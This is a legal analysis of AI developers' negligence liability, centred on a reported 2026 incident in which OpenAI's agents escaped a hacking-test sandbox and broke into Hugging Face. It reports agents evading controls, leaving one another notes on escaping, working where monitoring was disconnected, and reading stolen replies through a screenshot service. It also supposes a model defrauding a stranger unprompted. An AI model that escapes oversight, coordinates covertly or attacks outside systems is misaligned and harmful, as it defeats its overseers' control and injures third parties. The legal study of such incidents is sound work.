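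In California, a claim for negligent supervision usually requires proof that the employer knew, or should have known, that the employee posed a particular risk. Earlier complaints about the researcher would help prove this. If there were none, the claimant would do better to criticise how the company controlled the model, including how many people could use it, whether they needed it for their work, and whether anyone checked the records of what they asked it to do.

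A negligence claim does not require the model to have malfunctioned. The model did what the researcher asked, much as a car works properly when its owner lends it to someone who is obviously drunk. Ramakrishnan lists careless entrustment of dangerous but non-defective models among the harms that negligence covers but more specialised claims may miss.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

The best-known account of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeal about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. To decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of that precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Because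 the harbour was busy, he held that the barge should have had an attendant during working hours.

A precaution seldom removes a risk completely, so Hand's test compares its cost with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose that better isolation for a hacking test costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 1% to 0.1%. The expected loss falls from $5 million to $500,000. That $4.5 million reduction is more than double the cost of the precaution, so a developer that omits it is negligent under the test.

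The same test also limits how much precaution the developer must take. If a second layer of isolation would cost another $1 million and cut the chance from 0.1% to 0.02%, it would reduce expected harm by only $400,000. The developer could omit it without being negligent, even though some risk would remain.

The loss in this calculation includes harm to everyone the conduct endangers, not just the plaintiff. The burden includes delay and lost knowledge as well as money, so a developer can argue that tighter isolation would have made the test less informative. The developer would have to explain which questions the test would then have left unanswered.

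Jurors rarely see this formula. Ramakrishnan points out that under California's standard jury instruction, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Lawyers use the formula to organise their arguments, and expert witnesses can use it to explain why a precaution was or wasn't worthwhile.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

The 1% chance of a loss is the hardest figure in the example to estimate. Insurers can estimate how often warehouses burn down because they have records of thousands of fires, but there is no comparable record of AI agents escaping from tests. Experts who disagree about the chance of a loss may therefore reach opposite answers on breach. The table varies only that chance. Isolation still costs $2 million and removes nine-tenths of the risk of a $500 million loss.

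| Chance of the loss without better isolation | Expected saving | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $45,000 | No |
| 0.1% | $450,000 | No |
| 1% | $4.5 million | Yes |
| 10% | $45 million | Yes |

The precaution breaks even at a chance of about 0.44%, or one in 225. A jury would therefore need to decide only whether the chance was above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating it exactly. But if honest estimates fall on both sides of the figure, the formula cannot establish whether the precaution was worth taking. Hand conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the burden is the only one of his three quantities that can ever be measured, and that often even the burden cannot be.

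Uncertainty tends to help the defendant, because the claimant has to prove the breach, but it does not help much where the precaution takes little effort or money. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), an appeal from Australia, a ship's crew had let furnace oil leak into Sydney harbour, where it later caught fire. The Privy Council accepted that the risk of fire was small but held the ship's operators liable, because a reasonable engineer would have stopped a leak that was easy to stop and benefited no one.

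A claimant can also argue that the developer should have investigated before going ahead. If nobody knows whether an agent can get out of a sandbox, reasonable care may require a short trial with no live internet connection. Once staff know that agents have already reached the internet, they can no longer rely on a probability estimate that assumed the sandbox would hold.

### Evidence of what reasonable care requires

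The numbers the formula needs are often unavailable, so a trial would probably depend on more familiar evidence. Earlier incidents are the most useful to a claimant because they show that the danger was real and that the company knew about it. They need not be identical to the incident that harmed the claimant, but similar ones count for more.

A developer's own safety framework, which sets out how it will manage serious risks, can also be evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules can help show what reasonable care required. Breaking such a rule doesn't prove negligence by itself, because a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires. If courts gave safety frameworks too much weight, developers would have a reason to publish vague ones.

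Following industry custom helps a defendant, but a court can still find the defendant negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available device. This limit is especially relevant to AI testing because the customs are only a few years old and the few companies that set them are also the likely defendants.

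Statutes can make the standard of care more definite. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a safety law, the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, and the injured person was someone the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

The most relevant law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including for internal use. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has suggested that the July intrusion did harm on that scale, so Hugging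 Face would struggle to show that its losses were of the kind the Act was meant to prevent.

Some scholars would hold AI developers to a professional standard of care. Ramakrishnan cites Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), which explore a standard modelled on medical malpractice. Courts generally compare a doctor's treatment with what competent doctors customarily do, and they tolerate a range of accepted methods. Relying on custom spares jurors from choosing between rival experts in a technical field.

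A professional standard of care gives custom more authority than it had in *The T.J. Hooper*. That makes sense for medicine, which has long training, licensing and a large body of independent practitioners. AI developers have no licensing system, and most people who know how to contain an advanced model work for a company that might be sued. A professional standard introduced now could make following the current practices of a few laboratories a defence.

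### The warnings before the July intrusion

The California Attorney General argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. California also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court won't have to decide whether OpenAI was negligent. But Hugging Face could rely on many of the same facts in a negligence claim.

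The best evidence for a claimant is OpenAI's own account of the activity its staff had noticed by late May. Metz and Stone add in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that agents started finding Hugging Face credentials around then. OpenAI said that this activity appeared to be unrelated to the later attack, but it could still have alerted the company to the danger, because a warning sign does not have to be a cause of the accident that follows.

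OpenAI also could not easily defend itself by arguing that its leaders did not know about the message board, because section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats a company as knowing what its employees know and ought to have passed on.

Press reports based on unnamed sources are weaker evidence. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, describes notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's controls. It also describes earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Reuters could not establish that these events were linked to the July attack. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. OpenAI's report later confirmed that agents had been leaving notes for one another.

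According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, an OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before, and that staff tried to patch each weakness but could not anticipate everything a creative AI might do. A defendant could use this remark to argue that no sandbox is perfect, while a claimant could argue that a company that knows this has more reason to add a second barrier and watch the agents closely. The same article cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default. If that is right, the case closely resembles that of the unattended barge, although some monitoring was clearly in place by 27 June, when a tool raised the alert.

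OpenAI calls the hack unprecedented. Metz and Stone quote the company as conceding that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The jury must judge what was reasonable at the time, so this concession is not an admission of negligence. The company says it intended the models to stay inside the sandbox while their usual safeguards were off, but this meant it relied heavily on a protection that had already failed.

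CBS News quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the lawsuit singled the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". As a defence to negligence, this would conflict with *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Every laboratory may also find it hard to make models behave, but that does not mean every laboratory would continue a test after an alert like the one on 27 June.

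The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists what OpenAI says it has done since, including stronger safeguards and a system for identifying agents that act against its instructions. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code would normally prevent a claimant from using these improvements to prove that the earlier precautions were negligent. The rule is meant to avoid penalising companies for making repairs.

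OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the run continue looks harder to defend than the restart on 7 July. By 27 June it had much more reason to fear an escape than when the cyber tests began, and a short pause was evidently feasible, because it stopped the tests for about three days in early July. Before the restart, by contrast, it had blocked the weaknesses it knew about. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a new route after the restart. A claimant would therefore have to argue that a proper investigation in June would have uncovered the message board and led OpenAI to restart under tighter controls, or not at all.

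Timing also limits the use of California's larger figures. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. Only those before the attack could have warned the company about it. The same article describes an alleged escape on 20 September, when OpenAI detected an agent's behaviour within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours. That escape came too late to show what OpenAI should have known in July, but both it and the July attack would be strong evidence of notice for anyone its agents harm later.

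### The case for negligence, and the objections

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for AI developers largely because it covers harm whether or not there was a sale. Negligence is also easier to adjust than strict liability, because judges can narrow the duty of care or dismiss weak claims early if lawsuits threaten a valuable activity.

He also thinks negligence liability improves decisions inside companies. A general counsel can tell executives that careful testing will help protect the company in court. That argument is much weaker if the company must pay however careful it was. Lawsuits also expose the company's internal debates and safety procedures, because claimants have to investigate what it did. The damage to its reputation may deter carelessness more than the award does.

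Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge fault by assessing the company's policies and decisions, without understanding the model's inner workings, just as they can judge a careless driver without neuroscience. He is responding to critics who have long objected that AI models are too opaque for courts to judge fault. The July evidence supports his argument, since the alerts and the restart raise ordinary questions about management. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, similarly argues that tort law needs targeted changes for AI agents rather than a new system.

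A more serious objection is that negligence makes victims bear whatever risk remains after reasonable care. In the illustrative example, a developer that pays for better isolation still has a 0.1% chance of causing a $500 million loss. If that happens, the victims recover nothing in negligence, even though the developer chose to run the test and expected to profit from what it learned.

According to Ramakrishnan, the law professor Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, argues that current science can neither predict nor prevent some dangerous behaviour, so a court cannot name any precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that it can be negligent to go ahead at all. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

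This answer is persuasive in an extreme case but less so for a test with modest risk and real scientific value. A jury could reasonably find that the developer was right to run such a test, and the injured outsider would still go uncompensated. Weil's objection matters less for the July intrusion, where the developer could have stopped the run or cut the agents off from the internet.

Ramakrishnan accepts that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks. A company that tests thoroughly and records what it finds can show the jury that it was careful, but it also creates evidence that it knew about the risk, which may expose it to punitive damages. He doubts that strict liability would solve this, since proof of a defendant's knowledge would still tend to increase the award. He proposes regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or independent experts checking that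 developers properly investigate their models' risks.

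## Which losses can be recovered, and how far the chain of causation runs

A developer that tests a model carelessly is liable only for the kinds of loss that negligence law covers, and only if its carelessness caused them. Both limits matter for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, because an agent can cost a company a lot of money without injuring anyone or damaging property.

### What negligence pays for

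Bodily injury is the easiest loss to recover for. If an agent shuts down a hospital's ventilators, the injured patients can claim medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain. Damage to equipment is nearly as easy to recover for. If an agent turns off the cooling in a server room and the machines burn out, their owner can claim their value and the profit it lost while waiting for replacements. Lawyers call this lost profit consequential economic loss because it follows from damage to the claimant's own property.

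Lost business that does not result from physical damage is pure economic loss, which negligence law rarely covers. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut the power cable to a steel factory and admitted negligence. The copy of the judgment on judy.legal lists the factory's losses as £368 for physical damage, £400 for lost profit on the melt in progress, and £1,767 for four more melts it could not carry out. By a majority, the Court of Appeal awarded the first two sums and refused the third, although the same power cut had caused all three losses.

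Damages for distress without physical injury are also hard to recover. Ramakrishnan explains that American negligence law compensates such distress only in narrow circumstances, for example when someone sees a close relative killed or is in physical danger themselves. Someone whose private files were read by an AI agent will seldom qualify.

Corrupted data, copied data and the cost of responding to a break-in are harder to classify.

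### The rule against recovering pure economic loss

California's leading case concerns a natural gas leak that began in October 2015 at an underground storage facility run by the Southern California Gas Company outside Los Angeles. The company took four months to stop the leak, and about 15,000 people moved away. Local businesses, including a martial arts school and a day-care centre, sued for the income they lost when their customers left. None of the named claimants alleged any injury or property damage.

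In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that the gas company owed nearby businesses no duty to avoid causing them purely economic loss. California's default duty of care does not cover such loss, so the claimant has to establish an exception. The main exception is a "special relationship", which arises when the defendant mishandles a transaction that was meant to benefit the claimant. For example, the court had earlier allowed a restaurant to sue a builder who was late in renovating its premises, even though the landlord had hired him.

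Without such a transaction, Cuéllar could find no workable limit on who could sue. The claimants proposed to include every business within five miles. He saw no good reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles from the leak and refuse one 5.1 miles away. The businesses' employees and suppliers would have lost income too. Tying liability to the evacuation zone would also have given companies a financial reason to play down a danger, since they would owe more if more people were evacuated. Cuéllar admitted that the rule produces unfair results and called it "the least-worst rule out there". He suggested that businesses might insure themselves, because they can estimate their own possible losses far more easily than a gas company can estimate everybody's.

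English law had reached the same result after a laboratory leak. As Bannister recounts in *Foot & Mouth outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent*, Weller & Co auctioned cattle at the Guildford and Farnham markets, near a research institute that had imported foot-and-mouth virus for experiments. In late 1959 or early 1960, cattle near the institute caught the disease. The government closed the markets, and the auctioneers sued for their lost profits.

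In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), Widgery J assumed that the institute had carelessly let foot-and-mouth virus escape and could have foreseen the auctioneers' loss, but he still rejected their claim. The institute's duty of care arose from the risk of infecting cattle, so it owed that duty to cattle owners, and the auctioneers owned no cattle. In a passage quoted in the case summary of the same name, he noted that an outbreak also puts livestock hauliers out of work, leaves dairymen short of milk and loses feed merchants their sales.

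Virus escaped from the same site again in 2007. In the resulting case, the High Court dismissed claims by farmers whose animals had stayed healthy but could not be moved or sold under government restrictions, according to a summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. Some farmers said their animals had become too fat or too thin while the restrictions were in place. The judge accepted that this might be physical damage but considered it too indirect, because the restrictions had caused it rather than the virus.

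Australian law can be more generous. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, and Western Australia's rules then barred potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of that farm. The High Court of Australia let neighbouring growers claim for lost sales, though their crops were healthy. The company knew about the restriction, and the growers were an identifiable group who could do little to protect themselves. A business that an AI agent had singled out as a target could make a similar argument.

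Hugging Face is in a stronger position than the auctioneers, because the agents entered its own machines. The owners of the computers an agent enters are also a limited group, who can often be identified from activity logs. Cuéllar left open whether the same line-drawing problems arise in cyberspace, and cited *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), where the Pennsylvania Supreme Court allowed employees to sue a hospital group over stolen personal data even though their losses were purely financial. The employer had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it insecurely. A developer that runs an unsafe test also creates a risk, but it has no comparable relationship with its victims. In *Moore v. Centrelake Medical Group* (2022), a California appeal court applied the economic-loss rule even to patients whose own medical provider had suffered a data breach.

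### Whether data counts as property

Hugging Face could avoid this rule by showing that the agents had damaged its property. The authorities on altered data conflict:

| Case | What happened | Was it damage to physical property? |
|---|---|---|
| *R v Whiteley* (England, 1991) | A hacker altered and deleted files on a university network | Yes, because he had changed the magnetic particles on the disks |
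| Karlsruhe appeal court (Germany, 1995) | A company lost data stored on its computer | Yes, because interfering with stored data interferes with the disk |
| *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (Arizona, 2000) | A power cut wiped programming from a company's computers | Yes, because physical damage included loss of use and function |
| *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (California, 2003) | A database crashed during an update | No, because information has no material existence |
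| *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (Virginia, 2003) | Customers said AOL's software had disrupted their computers | No, because data and software are not tangible |

None of these decisions settles the question for a California negligence claim. The three American cases interpreted insurance policies, and *Whiteley* was a criminal prosecution under a law that Parliament has since changed. *Ward General* is the biggest problem for Hugging Face because a California court decided it. But the policy in that case required a "direct physical loss", and a judge could decide that negligence law has a different purpose.

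The argument for treating altered data as damaged property is fairly strong. An agent that wipes a disk physically changes it and makes it less useful to its owner. Copying is different because the owner still has the data. In *FMC v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1990), a federal appeals court applying California law said that merely holding copies of someone's documents does not ordinarily amount to conversion, the tort of taking over another person's property. A company whose confidential code an agent has copied may have a stronger claim under trade-secret law.

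Hugging Face's best argument is probably that a server under an intruder's control is damaged until someone rebuilds it, because the owner can't safely use it. That argument would cover the machines the agents took over, but not the cost of checking the others. *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) suggests that such costs are hard to recover. A former employee had sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the California Supreme Court held that the staff's lost time was not an injury to Intel's computers, which worked as before. The claim was for trespass to chattels, or interference with belongings, rather than negligence. But Ramakrishnan cites the case for the wider point that tort law offers no redress when a model repeatedly enters a database without causing tangible harm or data loss, even if the owner spends heavily to understand the threat.

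### The remedial black hole

Ramakrishnan regards that database as an example of what he calls the remedial black hole, where almost everyone would expect the victim to have a remedy but negligence law provides none. In another example, a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model, without being told to, defrauds a stranger. If a person did this, the stranger could sue for deceit. But nobody can sue a model, and the developer did not intend the fraud. So the stranger would have to sue the developer for negligence, where the rule against recovering pure economic loss is an obstacle.

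Ramakrishnan compares this with a share trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and repeats plausible remarks about the stock market, and a listener who acts on them loses money. The trader owes the listener nothing, even if the loss was foreseeable. A developer whose model commits fraud seems much more responsible than the parrot's owner, but he points out that existing doctrine does not distinguish between them.

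Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend the duty of care so that developers must take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. The claimant would still have to prove that the developer was careless. For the database, a court would borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The word "release" may not cover models kept in-house, but Ramakrishnan also discusses a developer that "loses control of" a model, and his main reasons apply to released and in-house models alike.

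One of those reasons is that the developer created both the agent and its tendency to misbehave, and so is more closely connected to the agent's wrong than an employer is to an employee's. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible, although the loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the employee's past behaviour should have warned the bank. A developer whose agents have already escaped from a sandbox has had a similar warning. Ramakrishnan also points to developers' promises to governments that they would guard against such behaviour, though he concedes that victims could rarely show they had relied on those promises.

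Judges may think a change of this size belongs to the legislature. Cuéllar noted that California's legislature had already made an exception for oil spills, which lets people recover lost profits without proving fault if they earn at least a quarter of their income from activities that use the affected natural resources. A legislature can set an income threshold like that more easily than a court can.

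The proposal would also make developers liable for negligence where the law it borrows from requires more serious fault. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this about the tort of publicising private facts, which currently requires recklessness, but still finds the case for a duty compelling. He does not address a further difficulty with the hacking statute, which allows some victims to sue but, in section 1030(g), excludes claims under the statute for negligent software design. A state court could still create a separate duty, but it would have to explain why it was borrowing from a statute that Congress had limited in this way.

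His proposal is more persuasive for break-ins than for fraud, because the duty could be owed only to the owners of the computers that the agents enter. It would let Hugging Face claim its response costs, but it would not help the much larger number of people who lose business because a service they use is offline.

### Factual cause

To establish factual cause, the claimant must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not merely that its model did. If a developer failed to monitor a test, but the agent would have escaped and wiped a server before anyone could react, the lack of monitoring did not cause the loss. The claimant would need to identify another precaution that would have prevented it, such as cutting the test off from the internet.

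Courts relax the requirement of but-for causation when it would let every wrongdoer escape liability. If agents from two careless developers each did enough to destroy the same server, both developers are liable, even though each could argue that the server would have been destroyed anyway. If only one developer's agent destroyed the server and nobody can tell which, the victim might rely on *Summers v. Tice* (1948). In that case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and one of them hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible.

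### Surprising plans, weak security and later crimes

Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a child is not liable if the child drops it on another child's foot and breaks a toe, because the danger that made the act careless was a shooting. Section 29 of the 2010 Restatement states the rule in roughly these terms.

An agent's surprising plan will not usually break the chain of causation. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), an allegedly drunk driver hit a man in a roadside telephone booth whose door had apparently jammed. The California Supreme Court let his claim against the companies responsible for the booth go to trial, because the companies needed to foresee only the general character of the event, not exactly how it would happen. OpenAI may not have foreseen that its agents would attack Hugging Face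 to learn about a scorer, but an attack on an outside computer is an obvious risk of a hacking test. A developer would have a better argument that the harm was unforeseeable if a model it was testing on bookkeeping designed a poison. California bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but developers can still argue that a harm was unforeseeable.

A victim's weak security normally reduces the award instead of defeating the claim. If Hugging Face had recoverable losses of $10 million and a jury found it 20% at fault, it would receive $8 million. A few states still reject the whole claim if the claimant was at all careless. OpenAI would gain less by blaming the users who had left their credentials exposed. Under California law, each defendant responsible for an injury is liable for all of the claimant's recoverable economic loss, so OpenAI would have to pay first and then seek contribution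 from the users.

A later crime does not break the chain of causation if the likelihood of that crime is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. If an agent posts stolen passwords on a public website and a thief uses them, the thief has done exactly what makes publishing passwords dangerous. English courts can be stricter with claimants. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council's contractors burst a water main and undermined a house. The occupier moved out and squatters wrecked the empty building. The Court of Appeal held that the council was not liable for the squatters' damage, though the judges gave different reasons.

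### From a test run to a customer

Suppose a developer ignores an alert during a hacking test of an AI agent. The agent escapes and breaks into a web-hosting company, where it burns out ten servers, wipes the disks of others and posts customers' passwords online. An online shop that rents space on those servers cannot trade for two days. The table assumes California law applies and the claimants can prove carelessness.

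| Loss | Can the claimant recover it from the developer? |
|---|---|
| The hosting company's burnt-out servers, and the profit lost while it replaces them | Yes |
| The hosting company's wiped data | Uncertain, because the authorities conflict |
| The hosting company's checks on machines the agent never entered | Probably not |
| The shop's lost sales | Probably not, because the loss is purely economic |
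| Money a thief takes from the shop's bank account with a posted password | Probably not, for the same reason, even though the theft was foreseeable |
| Lost earnings of a courier who delivers for the shop | No |

The shop therefore probably can't recover its losses in tort. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock company carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the people who had hired the ship lost the use of it for about two weeks. The US Supreme Court rejected their claim because the ship belonged to someone else. The shop is in much the same position because it rents its server space. It may have a contract claim against the hosting company, but hosting contracts often limit compensation to a refund of fees.

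Liability can extend further down the chain of causation when the harm is physical. If a clinic also used the hosting company and a patient was injured because staff could not open her records, her claim against the developer would be much stronger than the shop's, even though her injury was just as far removed from the test. She would still have to show that an injury of that kind was foreseeable.

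The result is less clear if the shop sells frozen food and its stock thaws because the freezer controls ran on the wiped servers. An English court might treat this as direct damage. In *British Celanese v Hunt* (1969), metal foil blew from a factory onto an electricity substation and stopped the claimant's machines. According to *Cases on Negligent Statements* (2017), the judge defined a direct victim as someone whose property suffered "by the operation of the laws of nature without any human intervention". But if the freezers failed because the hosting company's staff switched off healthy servers as a precaution, the developer could cite the claims that farmers lost in the 2007 foot-and-mouth litigation.

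### Victims in other countries

If the victim is abroad, the court must first decide which country's law applies. Courts in most of the EU follow the Rome II Regulation of 2007, and Britain kept the regulation's rules after Brexit. Under the general rule, the court applies the law of the country where the direct damage occurs, wherever the defendant acted. If an agent tested in San Francisco wrecked a server in Paris, a French court would normally apply French law. This could change the outcome, because French law has no general rule against recovering pure economic loss. The place of damage is harder to identify if the agent only copied a French company's data from a server in Ireland.

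If the two places' laws conflict and each place has a real interest in applying its own, California courts instead apply the law of the place whose interests would suffer more if its law were ignored. The developer would argue for California's economic-loss rule because it ran the test there, while a French victim would argue for French law. The victim might prefer to sue in France, but if the developer kept its assets in the United States, an American court would have to agree to enforce the French judgment.

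## Proving a case when the evidence is inside the company

Every claim described so far depends on the victim knowing which developer to sue. If an AI agent enters a company's servers, the company may see only strange commands arriving from ordinary internet services. Even if it recognises that an AI model sent them, it may not know which developer was running the model or what that developer's staff knew beforehand.

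### Finding out whose model it was

Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked it only after OpenAI got in touch on 20 July. According to Willison, OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day the attack became public, to ask about its effects, apparently without suspecting its own agents.

The agents' methods made tracing them harder. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes one case in which an agent used a public service that takes screenshots of web pages. The agent put a small program into a web address, had the service open that address, and read Hugging Face's reply from the screenshot. Hugging Face's records would presumably have shown the screenshot service as the visitor.

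In California, a claimant who does not yet know the defendant's name can sue "Doe" defendants under section 474 of the Code of Civil Procedure and substitute real names later. The California Attorney General has listed 100 Doe defendants alongside OpenAI. Once the case is under way, the claimant can subpoena the customer records of the services the agent passed through. But section 2035.010 of the same code forbids using pre-suit discovery to find out whom to sue. English courts are more helpful because, under *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974), they can order a third party that became involved in a wrong, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer.

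A plaintiff may also run out of time to sue. California normally allows three years to sue over damaged belongings and two for personal injury, and the time keeps running even if the plaintiff doesn't know the defendant's name. In *Bernson v. Browning-Ferris* (1994), the California Supreme Court made a narrow exception for defendants who deliberately conceal who they are. The exception might not apply to a developer that never checked whether its agents had hurt anyone, because that developer has not deliberately concealed anything.

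### Keeping the records

A claimant would want the agents' transcripts, the security alerts, the staff's messages about them and the sandbox's settings. The claimant might also need an exact copy of the model as it was on the day of the harm, because further training changes a model.

Companies routinely delete data, and they may do so until they have reason to expect a lawsuit. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeal court held that the duty to keep electronic evidence begins when litigation is probable, not merely possible. A developer that does not know its agents have caused damage can therefore delete the evidence without breaking any rule.

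OpenAI says it took the compromised package server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. According to Willison's timeline, the company also deleted the agents' messages at about that time. Both accounts can be true if the preserved storage still contains the messages, which a claimant's lawyers would want to check. Fifteen states later sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it keep all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. The letter is not a court order, but a company that receives such a letter can hardly claim it did not expect litigation.

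If a defendant destroys evidence anyway, the victim cannot bring a separate tort claim for that in California, the state's Supreme Court held in *Cedars-Sinai v. Superior Court* (1998). The judge can penalize the defendant, and the jury may infer that evidence the defendant wilfully suppressed would have hurt its case. Federal courts let jurors draw that inference from lost electronic records only if the defendant meant to deprive the other side of them.

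### Getting the records out

American claimants get most of their evidence through discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question the other's witnesses under oath before trial. To reach discovery, a claimant must file a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss. California lets claimants plead some facts "on information and belief", meaning that they believe the facts but cannot yet prove them. The California Attorney General pleads the whole case against OpenAI that way.

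The state could also issue subpoenas before suing, which a private victim cannot do. Even so, it alleges that OpenAI handed over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages sent to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If the allegation is right, a private claimant should expect a long fight to obtain internal evidence.

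Part of the dispute over evidence would concern trade secrets. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a tyre wanted the manufacturer's rubber formulas. A California appeal court held that claimants must show specifically why they need a trade secret to prove their case, and that these claimants had not. A developer could make the same objection to handing over model weights or training methods. It would have more trouble arguing that an on-call engineer's decision to let a test continue was a trade secret. Judges can also let only the lawyers and experts see secret material, although giving an expert a working copy of a hacking model would create a new risk of theft.

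Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers and, to a lesser extent, material prepared for litigation, but not the underlying facts. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers oversaw an investigation by a security firm, and the bank tried to withhold the firm's report from its customers' lawyers. A federal court in Virginia ordered disclosure in 2020 because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of litigation. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings, and a court could reason similarly about CrowdStrike's work if OpenAI wanted it mainly to fix its systems and inform the public.

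In claims covered by the European Union's new product liability directive, a court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce. The defendant can rebut this presumption.

### Finding an expert who will testify

Judges and jurors may need expert witnesses to help them understand the records. Ramakrishnan expects claimants to struggle to find qualified ones, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies or close to them. Former employees of the large developers founded and staff many of the independent groups that test models for dangerous abilities. He gives METR as an example of a group with such staff. Some of these former employees probably still hold shares in the developers, and the groups depend on the developers' goodwill for access to models. Academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms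 with the industry.

California judges must also exclude speculative expert opinion under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Testimony from an expert who has never seen a similar test environment would be easy to challenge as speculative. But some of the most important questions do not require an AI specialist. A security engineer from a bank could explain what a competent team does when a monitoring tool reports that something is probing the internal network, as OpenAI's did on 27 June.

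### When the accident is evidence of fault

Sometimes a claimant can prove carelessness without knowing what the defendant did. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in a Liverpool street. He could not say who had dropped it or how. The English court allowed his claim because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

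In California, res ipsa loquitur applies if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence, something under the defendant's exclusive control caused it, and the claimant's own conduct was not responsible. Once the claimant establishes these conditions, section 646 of the Evidence Code requires the jury to find negligence unless the defendant produces evidence that it was careful. If the defendant does, the jury weighs that evidence and may still infer negligence from the accident.

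Hugging Face could probably prove that OpenAI had control. OpenAI ran the models, the sandbox and its own copy of the package software, although another company, JFrog, wrote that software. Hugging Face's security flaws helped the agents once they arrived, but do not explain why the agents were on the internet.

The condition about negligence is harder to satisfy because people have almost no experience with AI agents that escape from tests, compared with centuries of experience with barrels. OpenAI would say that an agent can find an unknown flaw even when everyone has been careful. The company reportedly admitted more than 80 losses of control, which might mean that escapes happen despite reasonable care or that its precautions were routinely inadequate.

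Ramakrishnan thinks exclusive control is weak evidence of whether an AI developer was careless. He prefers the test in section 17 of the 2010 Restatement, which depends on whether this type of accident ordinarily results from the negligence of a class of people that includes the defendant. He argues that even that test needs to be more specific for AI.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Many states already have a malfunction doctrine in product liability. If a nearly new car's steering fails on a straight road, the driver may be able to get the case to a jury without identifying the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would apply a similar rule in negligence cases, where it would not depend on a sale.

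The claimant would have to show that the model clearly malfunctioned. Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers behaviour that is closely comparable to a human's and would be a serious and harmful legal wrong, such as a crime or an intentional tort, if a human did it. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. Proof of such a malfunction would allow the jury to find the developer careless, even without expert evidence. The claimant would still have to prove everything else, including that this developer's model caused the harm.

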